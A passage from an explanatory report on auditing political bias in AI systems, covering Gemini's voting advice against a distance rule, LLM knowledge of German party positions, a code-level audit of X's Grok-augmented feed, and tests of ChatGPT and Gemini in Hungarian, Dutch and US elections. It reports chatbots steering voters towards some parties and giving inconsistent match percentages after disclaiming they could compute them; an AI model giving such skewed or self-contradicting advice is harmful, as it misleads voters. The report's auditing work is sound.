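- Directional logic: a simple directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's, so a party gains by being further out on the voter's side. With the same importance weights, Q scores 89 and P scores 40.
- Different weights: no set of weights would put Q ahead, because P is at least as close to the voter on every issue.

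If the other system were also an open formula, the critic could read it and see which of the first two reasons applied. But Gemini would return Q's name in both cases. The prompt told it to fill in the table without comment, so there were no stated reasons to examine.

More experiments could narrow the possible explanations. If testers put the experts' party positions in the prompt and the extra AfD recommendations disappeared, Gemini's own placements of the parties would be the likely cause. Also replacing the party names with letters would remove the influence of whatever the model associates with those names. Atkinson and Saproza did neither, but other researchers have used both techniques on related tasks.

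A mismatch in how the tax question was coded could also explain the result. The prompt describes the tax scale in the opposite direction from the paper's table of survey questions. According to a footnote, the tax item is reversed, so the prompt is correct if the reversal came before the upload. If it came afterwards, Gemini would have read a wish for more social services as a wish for lower taxes, which could have pushed its advice to the right. Anyone with the uploaded files could check this.

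### Limits of the experiment

The comparison used only three issues, while the Wahl-O-Mat uses 38 statements. It left out the war in Ukraine, on which the parties disagree sharply. The voters were also unusually easy for a chatbot to advise, because they had exact numerical preferences and no earlier conversations that might affect the answer.

Atkinson and Saproza uploaded data on 20 respondents at a time because prompting Gemini separately for each person would have taken too long, and they thought one large file would make the task too demanding. They don't report whether people received the same advice when Gemini processed their data separately. They also tested only one model and suggest that others repeat the analysis with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

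The experiment measures a bias relative to one defensible rule, which is based on experts' judgements from the Chapel Hill survey. The Wahl-O-Mat uses the parties' own answers instead, and might have recommended the AfD more or less often. Atkinson and Saproza cite research by Gatti that found a positive correlation between congruence measured from expert surveys and from VAAs, but correlated measures can still produce different recommendations for many voters.

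### Whether language models know the parties' positions

An LLM with inaccurate information about party positions will match voters badly, even if its matching method is sound. In *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, Chalkidis (2024) tested two open-weight Mistral AI models on a voting advice application (VAA) for the 2024 European Parliament elections. The test covered 27 parties and 30 statements, and counted only whether a party agreed or disagreed with each statement.

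The larger model, Mixtral, was right 82% of the time, but its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across political groups. It did better on groups with a distinct profile, such as the Greens and the far right, than on the centre-right. Accuracy rose to 91% when Chalkidis gave the model the passage the VAA's experts had used to determine the party's position. Letting it search the web added only about three percentage points.

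Models also had trouble with Germany's centre parties. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models on 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mats for 11 elections. The models had to say whether a given party had answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and only exact matches counted as correct. GPT-4o did best, but accuracy was particularly low for the SPD and CDU/CSU. A plausible reason is that knowing whether a party leans left or right is less help in predicting its answers when the party is near the centre.

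*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger German test, which asked 39 models for 4,788 positions that 64 parties had taken in the federal elections from 2013 to 2025. No model was consistently accurate. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini scored highest, at 67.1% each. Answering "agree" every time would have scored 47.5%. Small European models had a median accuracy of 31%, according to *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the benchmark.

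The German test included a neutral option, very small parties and elections more than a decade old, so the drop from 82% to 67% doesn't mean that models got worse. The best models in that test were also well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

Models may also identify parties' relative positions correctly without identifying how far apart they are. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested seven models on how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised various issues in their manifestos. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right in 58% of cases, whereas always naming the same party would have scored 22%. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right 22% of the time, below the 38% they would have scored by always choosing the lowest level. Accuracy rose to 96% when the prompt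 contained the correct levels.

A distance rule requires the distances as well as the order. A model with only the order might match a voter to the correct side of politics but the wrong party, which is roughly what Gemini did. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Attia and Chudziak measured how much parties wrote about an issue, not which side they took, and they cite other research in which LLMs' placements of parties closely tracked expert surveys. Giving Gemini the expert positions would test the explanation directly.

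### A model's own answers and its advice

Many studies of political bias ask a model for its own opinions. Dormuth and colleagues did this with two DeepSeek models and ChatGPT. On average, the three models' answers agreed 79% with the Greens, 47% with the CDU and 28% with the AfD.

Gemini recommended the AfD more often than the distance rule did, although the figures above might lead one to expect LLMs to steer voters away from the party. The two results don't contradict each other, because Dormuth and colleagues didn't test Gemini. But they suggest that testing a model's own answers is a poor substitute for testing its advice.

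The models' answers also change with what users say about themselves, and people reveal a lot about themselves when they ask for voting advice. When Batzner and colleagues introduced the user as the CDU/CSU's parliamentary leader, GPT-4o's agreement with that party rose by more than 24%, while Claude 3 Sonnet's rose by just over 2%.

The scoring formula can also make a model that avoids taking sides look balanced. Claude 2.1 scored between 51% and 57% agreement with each of the six parties, but only between 4% and 14% when Batzner and colleagues counted only exact matches. The model had mostly answered "neutral", and the Wahl-O-Mat formula gives that answer half a point whenever the party takes a side.

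### Newer models with the party's position supplied

Accuracy rose above 90% in the tests that supplied the party's position. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, examined this more closely with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash. They asked each model about a party's position and gave it a short passage on that position, based on the parties' own explanations in the 2025 German and Dutch VAAs. They then made controlled changes to the passage. Three smaller LLMs judged whether each answer represented the position correctly, avoided taking sides and showed the right degree of certainty.

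In the German tests, the models passed 97% of these checks when the passage was clear. Surrounding the passage with irrelevant text or replacing it with an opposing party's position made almost no difference overall. The score fell to 86% when there was no relevant passage, 85% when the passage was vague and 80% when two passages contradicted each other. Answers also changed with the party's name and the language of the reply. Peters and colleagues attribute the failures to what the models already associated with each party. These scores come from LLM judges and cover more than factual accuracy, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in the earlier tests.

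Wahl.Chat searched the parties' manifestos but still often differed from the parties' own answers. The results suggest that this happened because the manifestos may not address a Wahl-O-Mat statement directly. Dormuth and colleagues found that the mismatch ranged from 21% for the AfD to 32% for the Greens. Because this inaccuracy affects some parties more than others, it could bias a ranking even if the matching itself were fair.

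Peters and colleagues found encouraging evidence that newer models can report a clearly stated position. However, they didn't ask the models to recommend a party, so their results don't show whether these models would also recommend the AfD more often than a distance rule does.

### What agreement with a benchmark can replace

A benchmark lets outsiders assess a model's advice without seeing its weights or training data. Atkinson and Saproza found the extra AfD recommendations this way. A newspaper could run the same test before offering a chatbot to its readers, and again whenever the developer changed the model. For these purposes, comparing results can reasonably replace inspecting the model.

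An overall agreement rate doesn't replace the rule for an individual voter. Someone who knows that Gemini's advice matches the distance rule's for 68% of people can't tell whether they are among the other 32%. To find out, they would have to run the rule on their own answers, which would give them a recommendation that anyone could recompute. They would then need the LLM only for other tasks, such as explaining the issues.

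The benchmark measures a party's loss of recommendations but not the cause. Higher agreement wouldn't necessarily protect the party, because an agreement rate doesn't measure which parties benefit from the disagreements. A model could agree with the rule for 95% of voters and recommend a single party to the other 5%, the share of the vote a party normally needs to enter parliament in Germany.

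## Reading the code: the audit of X's recommender

Atkinson and Saproza could only guess why Gemini recommended the AfD so often, because they had only its output to study. An auditor with a recommender's source code may be able to find the cause. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, which includes political posts. In 2025 X added its own LLM, Grok, to that code.

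In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) of the University of St. Gallen examined how much of this system outsiders can check. They cite a review of 176 studies of algorithm audits in which only one, a study of news apps, had read source code.

### Tracing the feed backwards

The release contains about 615,000 lines of code. Reading it from beginning to end would take too long and would still miss the weights, thresholds and prompts that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started with the finished timeline and worked backwards:

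1. **Choose what to inspect.** They used X's public statements to list features that were live or new, such as Grok and paid verification. They didn't treat these statements as evidence of what the code does.
2. **Start at the timeline.** They found the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each feature on the list.
3. **Check that the code runs.** They set aside any code that the current feed never calls.
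4. **Trace each signal to its source.** They followed it until they found its origin in the release or reached an outside service, a missing module or a setting stored elsewhere.
5. **Classify and record.** They gave each component one of four ratings and listed every missing dependency as a "dead end".

Without the third step, an auditor might have accused X of favouring verified users through a rule that the feed no longer applies. The 2025 update left old code in place, and this code refers to 36 settings that the release no longer defines. One of them had let verified users' posts reach people who didn't follow them, without the normally required like or follow from someone in the recipient's network.

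The four ratings, or tiers, describe how much an outsider can see:

| Tier | What the release shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its parameters | The formula that converts a user's reputation score to a scale of 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, which is 0.75 by default but which X can override |
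| III. Interface only | A request to an outside service or model, and the kind of result it returns | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

On this scale, Smartvote's distance formula would be in tier I. A chatbot that names a party would be in tier III.

### How one post reaches the feed

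Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the tiers with a reply by a user who has the paid blue checkmark. In their example, X is preparing the feed of someone who doesn't follow this user.

1. **Sourcing.** X gathers about 1,700 posts for the feed. One service finds the reply by combining about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Hidden settings determine which sources run (tier II), and several sources search outside indexes (tier III).
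2. **First filters.** Fixed rules remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old (tier I).
3. **Adding information.** Outside services supply the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the post fits the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels (tier III).
4. **Ranking.** A model named Navi predicts the probability of 15 reactions, such as a like or a reply (tier III). The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, but the release doesn't give the weights (tier II). It then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. With these default values, the reply keeps about 56% of its score.
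5. **Later filters.** Four filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent. The filters' rules are visible (tier II), but Grok's reasons for the labels are not (tier III).
6. **Mixing.** X inserts adverts, account suggestions and other modules at fixed positions (tier I). A video carousel comes from a product whose code is missing (tier IV).

Grok's labels can affect the feed through the four filters, as an input to the ranking model, and through an adjustment to the score after ranking. But every Grok switch is off by default in the released code, though X can change the defaults. The audit therefore shows where Grok could act, but not whether it removed or moved any post in the live feed.

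Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that determine which posts X filters out and how it ranks the rest fall into the two least inspectable tiers. This is true of the ranking models and Grok's labels, but the age limit (tier I) and the ranking weights (tier II) are more open. An outsider can follow the order of the steps but can't calculate where the reply would end up.

### What Grok's labels reveal

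Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post. They include the post's topic, whether it is spam or low quality, a "slop" score and its political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. The release doesn't define any of these terms. A post criticising a government could count as low quality under one definition and not under another, and an auditor couldn't tell which definition Grok applied.

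A label's name is weak evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, Meta's AI agent. When Meta's software blocked certain web addresses, it gave the agent "safety blocklist" as the reason, but the list included the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

The political label is the most sensitive. According to a comment in X's code, it is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. This is consistent with the rest of the release, where no filter, ranking input or score adjustment uses the label. However, the code can count how many left, right and neutral posts X showed a viewer and log the totals with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default.

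The audit found no evidence that X ranks posts by their politics, but it couldn't rule this out for the whole system, because services outside the released code can read both the labels and the logs. Even if ranking ignores the labels, the logs could reveal a lot about a person's political interests, and X doesn't tell users about them.

### The 13 dead ends

The trail left the release at 13 points:

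| What the feed's code depends on | What is missing | Tier | Part of Grok's labelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navi ranking model | The model, its inputs and its learned weights | III | No |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | The model and the definitions of the reactions it predicts | III | No |
| Interest-similarity scores | The services that supply them | III | No |
| Reputation scores | The data and settings behind them | II | No |
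| Evergreen posts | How X chooses them | IV | No |
| Evergreen videos | How X fills the index | III | No |
| Gold, grey and legacy verification badges | How X assigns them | IV | No |
| Video carousel | The whole product | IV | No |
| 30 ranking weights | The values in use | II | No |
| On/off switches | The values in use | II | Partly |
| Grok's annotations | The prompts and the model | III | Yes |
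| Grok's label definitions | The full set, including the political categories | IV | Yes |
| Grok's topic categories | The ID numbers that link scores to topics | III | Yes |

The count of 13 gaps depends on how one groups them, since a single row covers all 30 ranking weights. It is less informative than the questions the gaps leave unanswered. According to Bekavac and Mayer, outsiders can't establish how much verification affects ranking, how Grok's classifications affect moderation, or which reactions X has set the feed to maximise.

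### Gaps that existed before Grok

Only three of the 13 dead ends are entirely about Grok's labelling. Most of the others come from ordinary secrecy about models, data and settings, which was already a problem in the first release. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing described that release as "highly redacted" and incomplete.

The ranking model was also hard to understand before Grok. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 ranker as a neural network that used several thousand inputs to predict each reaction. Publishing its learned weights would not have made it explainable.

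Paid verification shows how a readable rule can disappear into such a model, in this case because of Navi rather than Grok. In March 2023, the code multiplied a verified author's score by four for followers and by two for everyone else. Critics could point to those numbers and demand that X change them. The 2025 code no longer has this boost, but it still gives the ranking model the author's checkmark status. The model may have learned to favour verified authors, penalise them or ignore the checkmark, and the release doesn't show which.

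Grok's main effect is on moderation. In 2023, X published the training code for an abuse classifier with eight named labels, but withheld its weights and data. Bekavac and Mayer put this classifier in tier III, the same tier as Grok's annotations, so on their scale outsiders lost little access when Grok arrived. But in their view, a researcher who obtained the old classifier could study where it drew the line between abuse and acceptable posts and get the same result each time, while Grok might label the same post differently on a second attempt.

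They overstate the problem when they call an LLM's labels irreproducible "by construction", because an operator can remove most of the variation by fixing the model's version and settings. X also generates the labels once for each post and stores them, so an auditor who had them could recompute the filters' decisions without running Grok again. The labels wouldn't show why Grok had classified a post as spam.

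The same questions are likely to arise at other companies. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg as saying, on Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, that the company was working on merging LLMs with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Unlike X, Meta hasn't published its recommender's code, so an outside auditor couldn't even list the dead ends.

### What changed after the audited release

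Bekavac and Mayer audited the version from September 2025, and X has since published much more:

| Release | Main additions | Important parts still missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The first code release, with some ranking weights in a companion repository | The trained ranking model and its data |
| September 2025 (audited) | A rebuilt feed pipeline and Grok's labels | The ranking weights, the trained models and Grok's prompts |
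| January 2026 | A new repository with a ranker adapted from Grok | The ranking weights, the trained model and its data |
| May 2026 | A small trained version of the ranker and code for classifying posts | The ranking weights and the full-size model |
| August 2026 | The ranking weights, more filters and the code that trains the ranker | The full-size model and some of the prompts |

The auditors left out the January repository because they had already begun their analysis and X's help pages still referred to the old one. Nobody has repeated the full audit on the later code, and most of the evidence about that code comes from news reports and X's own descriptions.

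The January release changed Grok's role. According to X's description in *X For You Feed Algorithm*, a transformer called Phoenix now ranks every post. Transformers are the type of neural network behind LLMs, and X adapted this one's code from an open version of Grok. Phoenix predicts how a viewer will react to each post, rather than writing text or judging which posts deserve attention. The audited code also included Phoenix, but it was switched off by default.

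Researchers criticised the January release. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that X now leaves more of the decisions to neural networks that even its engineers can't fully understand. X also withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons", although it had published such weights in 2023.

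X published them on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists many of the values. They fit into a simple formula:

score = Σ wₖ × pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the viewer will react in a particular way, and wₖ is the weight of that reaction. The probabilities in this example are invented, but the weights are X's:

| Reaction | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution |
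|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 |
| Sharing a copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.0234 |
| Total | | | 0.0966 |

If the viewer doesn't follow the author, the score falls to about 0.072, because the August settings multiply it by 0.75, the same factor that Bekavac and Mayer found as a default. The weight for reports is very large, but the formula multiplies it by the predicted chance that this viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports the post has received. X explained that viewers are on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it.

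Outsiders can now check this arithmetic, see which reactions X rewards, and compare versions. For example, a reply counted as much as 27 likes in 2023 and 10 likes in August 2026. The audit's finding about missing weights is therefore out of date, and those weights have moved from tier II to tier I.

But outsiders still can't tell why the model predicted a 1% chance of a reply. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said people can run the ranker outside the company. For this, X supplies only a small demonstration version of the trained model. It has two transformer layers, according to *x algorithm*, a copy of the repository with X's notes on the May release. The live model is larger, so the two may rank the same posts differently.

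Some of the prompts behind the labels are also missing. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blog post, examines a part of the August code that looks for coordinated spam in replies. An LLM flags suspicious replies, and fixed rules then confirm or reject each one. A confirmed reply gets a ranking score of zero and a label that can limit its visibility. X left out the LLM's prompts so that the system would be harder to game.

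Although the prompts are missing, the code shows which replies the LLM checks for spam. It skips replies under posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers and exempts accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments and officials. Because X published this rule, citizens can debate whether officials should be exempt, but they can't debate the LLM's definition of spam in the same way.

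The August release shows which reactions X rewards, at least in that version, and so answers one of the three questions that Bekavac and Mayer couldn't. Outsiders still can't see how LLM classification affects moderation, or most of what the ranking model has learned. Another audit would have to determine whether the new model still uses verification status and whether X has disclosed how it selects evergreen posts.

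### What auditors still need

Bekavac and Mayer ask for four additions to X's code releases. For each kind of Grok label, X should publish the prompt templates, the training objectives and measures of accuracy. This would move Grok's features from tier III to tier II. X should also publish the live values of the settings, which would move tier II components to tier I. The August release included some of these values. Finally, X should mark which code each product runs, and number its releases to match the versions in use.

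For the political labels, they would also request the definition of each category, a sample of stored labels, the live setting of the logging switch and a list of the systems that read the logs. With these, a researcher could check whether Grok mislabels one side more often and whether the labels are used for advertising or profiling. EU law may allow approved researchers to request such material, although it doesn't mention source code.

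Even complete code can't show how often a rule acts on real posts or how it affects users' feeds. Auditors need logs or observations of the running system for that, and some way to confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In July 2026, Elon Musk promised to publish the entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to compare it with the code in use, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

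Any such check would soon go out of date. Musk said in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, yet the audited repository received only two substantial updates in the next two and a half years. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that Musk announced two more changes to the ranking in October 2026, two months after X published its weights.

Partial code can still help researchers test a design. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 recommender in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. They wanted to know whether its scoring formula gave extra exposure to posts linking to unreliable sources. Because the formula adds up the predicted reactions, many expected likes and reposts can make up for a lack of expected replies.

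Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. It worked better to lower a post's score unless the model also predicted enough replies and quotes, which take more thought than a like. As with the Smartvote study, the researchers could replace one part of a published formula and measure the result. But they had to simulate the users' behaviour and the model's predictions, so the experiment can't show how much the change would affect the live feed.

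## Testing deployed feeds and chatbots from outside

Outsiders can record what X and ChatGPT deliver to users without the companies' help, even though they can't see X's full-size ranking model or ChatGPT's hidden instructions. The results reflect every setting, filter and model in use at the time. Working out what caused a result is harder, because a feed or an answer also depends on the user's history.

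### What each method controls for

| Method | What researchers control | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | The account's profile and behaviour | Whether real people would behave the same way |
| Donated user data | Which data they record | Users' habits and histories, and who agrees to take part |
| Field experiments | Which version of the service each person uses | Whether people keep to it, and what the company changes meanwhile |
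| Repeated questions to a chatbot | The wording, the number of attempts and sometimes the account's history | Whether voters would ask in the same way |

Researchers open and run their own test accounts, called "sock puppets". They can give two accounts the same behaviour but different ages, so any difference between the feeds must come from the platform's response to age or from chance. Volunteers can also donate data, typically by installing a browser extension that records what they see. Their behaviour is real, but two volunteers differ in so many ways that researchers can't easily tell why their feeds differ.

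A field experiment randomly assigns people to different versions of a service. The groups are then alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences in opinion between them to the version they used.

Testers have to ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly because its answers vary by chance. Many send their questions through an API, a connection meant for software developers. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study from Princeton University, this method misses much of what voters see, because the commercial apps add their own instructions, tools and memory of earlier conversations.

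### Political posts in X's feed

For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 test accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They invented 14 users, or personas, with demographic details based on census data and political outlooks on a Pew Research Center typology. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

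Each account spent about half its time on the algorithmic "For You" feed and half on the "Following" feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. The researchers compared the two:

amplification = (share of posts in For You ÷ share of posts in Following − 1) × 100%

Political posts made up 38.0% of the Following feed. X amplified them by 14.2%, which means that they made up about 43% of the For You feed. The results varied with the account's political leaning ("n.s." marks results that are not statistically significant):

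| Type of post | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1% (n.s.) | −1.4% (n.s.) | −17.0% |
| Polarising | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (n.s.) |

Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both received more right-leaning posts, by similar proportions, so X was not simply giving people more of what they agreed with. The evidence that X amplified political posts more for left-leaning accounts is weak, since that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The 80% figure for toxic posts looks large partly because such posts were rare, making up 3.9% of the Following feed across all accounts.

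The audit also tested whether X responds to a user's apparent age, gender or location. Each persona had 80 accounts that followed the same instructions. Twenty kept the original profile, 20 had a different age, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. On average the changes made little difference, but 26 of 252 comparisons for individual personas were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. X may therefore respond to the same detail in opposite ways for different kinds of user. Morosini and colleagues treat this part of the audit as exploratory.

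All the accounts were new, and X may treat established users differently. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the percentages measure the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking.

### Whether X's feed changes opinions

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a field experiment from the summer of 2023. The researchers paid active US users of X to keep to a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Of these, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

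The table compares people who switched with similar people who stayed where they were, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 (n.s.) |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (n.s.) |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (n.s.) |
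| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (n.s.) |

Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the first result of 0.7 to 8.7 points. They also include people who didn't keep to their assigned feed, though about 85% of participants said they mostly or always did.

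The algorithm didn't measurably change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. The changes in attitude seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because of whom people followed. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they switched back. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. This may explain why an earlier study found no political effect from switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure, and so react differently to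 the same posts.

The Following feed is therefore not a neutral baseline. In the agent-run audit, the accounts even followed users chosen from X's suggestions, so comparing the two feeds could miss any influence X had already exerted through those suggestions.

Gauthier and colleagues also collected data donated by several hundred participants, who ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were 19.9% more common, liberal posts were 3.1% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58.1% less common. Real users in 2023 and artificial ones in 2024 thus received similar increases in right-leaning posts, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o's behaviour or an unusual group of volunteers produced the result.

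Audit findings about TikTok can change quickly. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reports on 68 test accounts run in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account first searched for its assigned topic and watched matching videos, then browsed TikTok's recommendations for up to 15 days. Some topics were political or controversial, and cooking served as a neutral baseline for how strongly TikTok personalises feeds in general.

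Accounts interested in US politics gradually received more left-leaning videos, whereas earlier audits had found that TikTok pushed users to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events may be responsible. TikTok could also have changed its algorithm, or left-leaning videos could have become more popular. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using the test accounts.

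### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Estimates of how many people use AI for election information vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites estimates of 8% of US adults, from the Pew Research Center, and 40%, from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered US voters, in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots.

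Fewer people ask for voting advice. According to Tech Policy Press, nearly 5% of UK voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before local elections in May, and one in ten Dutch citizens planned to use one for advice in the October 2025 parliamentary election. Anthropic reported that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude, in a sample from one week in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

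These figures measure different things. Looking up election information can mean checking a registration deadline, which is far more common than asking whom to support. Some surveys ask what people have done, and others ask what they plan to do. People may also disagree about whether reading an AI summary above search results counts as using AI. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said they encountered such summaries at least sometimes.

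Anthropic's figure counts conversations, which makes it much lower than a count of people. If every user had 500 conversations with Claude in a year and asked for voting advice in one of them, only 0.2% of conversations would include such a request. The sample week was also more than a month before the election. None of these figures is a good substitute for the others, and assessing the influence of chatbot advice requires knowing how many people ask for it.

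### ChatGPT with and without its memory

Most tests of chatbots start with a blank account, but ChatGPT's memory lets it use information from a person's earlier conversations. To measure the difference this makes, the Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, just before the November 2026 midterm elections. An extension submitted political questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about candidates' positions or the news, and others asked whom to vote for.

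Two LLMs, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory. Because ChatGPT's answers vary even without memory, the researchers compared the rating gap between an answer with memory and one without to the gap between two answers without it. If the gaps were 0.7 and 0.6 points, for example, memory would account for 0.1 points.

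The actual difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side. A shift in that direction can make an answer more balanced. One Republican in Ohio, for example, got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it.

The LLM judges found an outright recommendation of how to vote in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to the voting-advice questions, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so the shift came mainly from what the answers emphasised. Such a small shift would be almost impossible for one user to notice, but it could still matter if it occurred in millions of conversations. The study didn't measure whether it changed anyone's opinion.

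The researchers describe these results as preliminary. They studied only one chatbot, ChatGPT, and one of the judges came from the company that makes it. They don't know which remembered details changed the answers. ChatGPT might have inferred a user's party, or responded to an interest in farming or health care that is more common among one party's supporters.

### Voting advice in Hungary and the Netherlands

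The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini before Hungary's 2026 election. Its preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), covers 200 answers. The researchers used a draft questionnaire from the Hungarian VAA Voksmonitor to write five sets of political views, each identical to one party's positions. They entered each set 20 times per chatbot, asking ten times whom to vote for and ten times what percentage matched each party.

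This design avoids the argument over which matching rule defines good advice, because a voter who agrees with a party on every question is a perfect match under any ordinary rule.

When asked whom to vote for, Gemini named Fidesz, the governing party, in all ten runs with the Fidesz profile. With the profile of Tisza, the main opposition party, it named Tisza in one of ten runs. ChatGPT named Fidesz in half the runs with the Fidesz profile, but never named Tisza with the Tisza profile. In half of the Tisza runs, it named the small Democratic Coalition as the closest match. According to Simon's Liberties article *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority.

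Ten runs can reveal a large difference but can't measure it precisely. Even if ChatGPT's true success rate with Tisza were 25%, about one in 18 sets of ten runs would have no successes. Gemini succeeded ten times with one profile and once with the other, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

When asked for percentages, both chatbots often warned that they couldn't calculate an exact match, then produced figures anyway. With the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT gave the socialist party MSZP a match of 25–35% in one run and 60–70% in another. It also scored parties that weren't standing, but it never scored Tisza.

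Tisza became a major party only in 2024, so old training text may be part of the reason. But Gemini gave Tisza a percentage in 90% of its answers, so it had at least some information about the party. The test can't show what went wrong in either chatbot.

The Dutch data protection authority found a similar pattern before the October 2025 election. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) compares four chatbots with StemWijzer and another Dutch VAA, Kieskompas. The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%.

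According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), the chatbots hardly ever recommended parties such as the Christian democratic CDA or the farmers' party BBB, even to voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly. This is stronger evidence of bias than the high share for two parties, because the test voters might really have matched those two.

The authority didn't think the bias was deliberate. TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* quotes the authority's view that the failings result from "the way AI chatbots operate". In a statement published by Security Management, the authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice because nobody can clearly see or check how they work. It also asked the companies to prevent this. The government later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it had begun talks with providers,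 partly because of these findings.

### Wrong deadlines and weak refusals in the US midterms

Facts about how to vote are easier to check than advice because there is usually an official answer. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots and search tools that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

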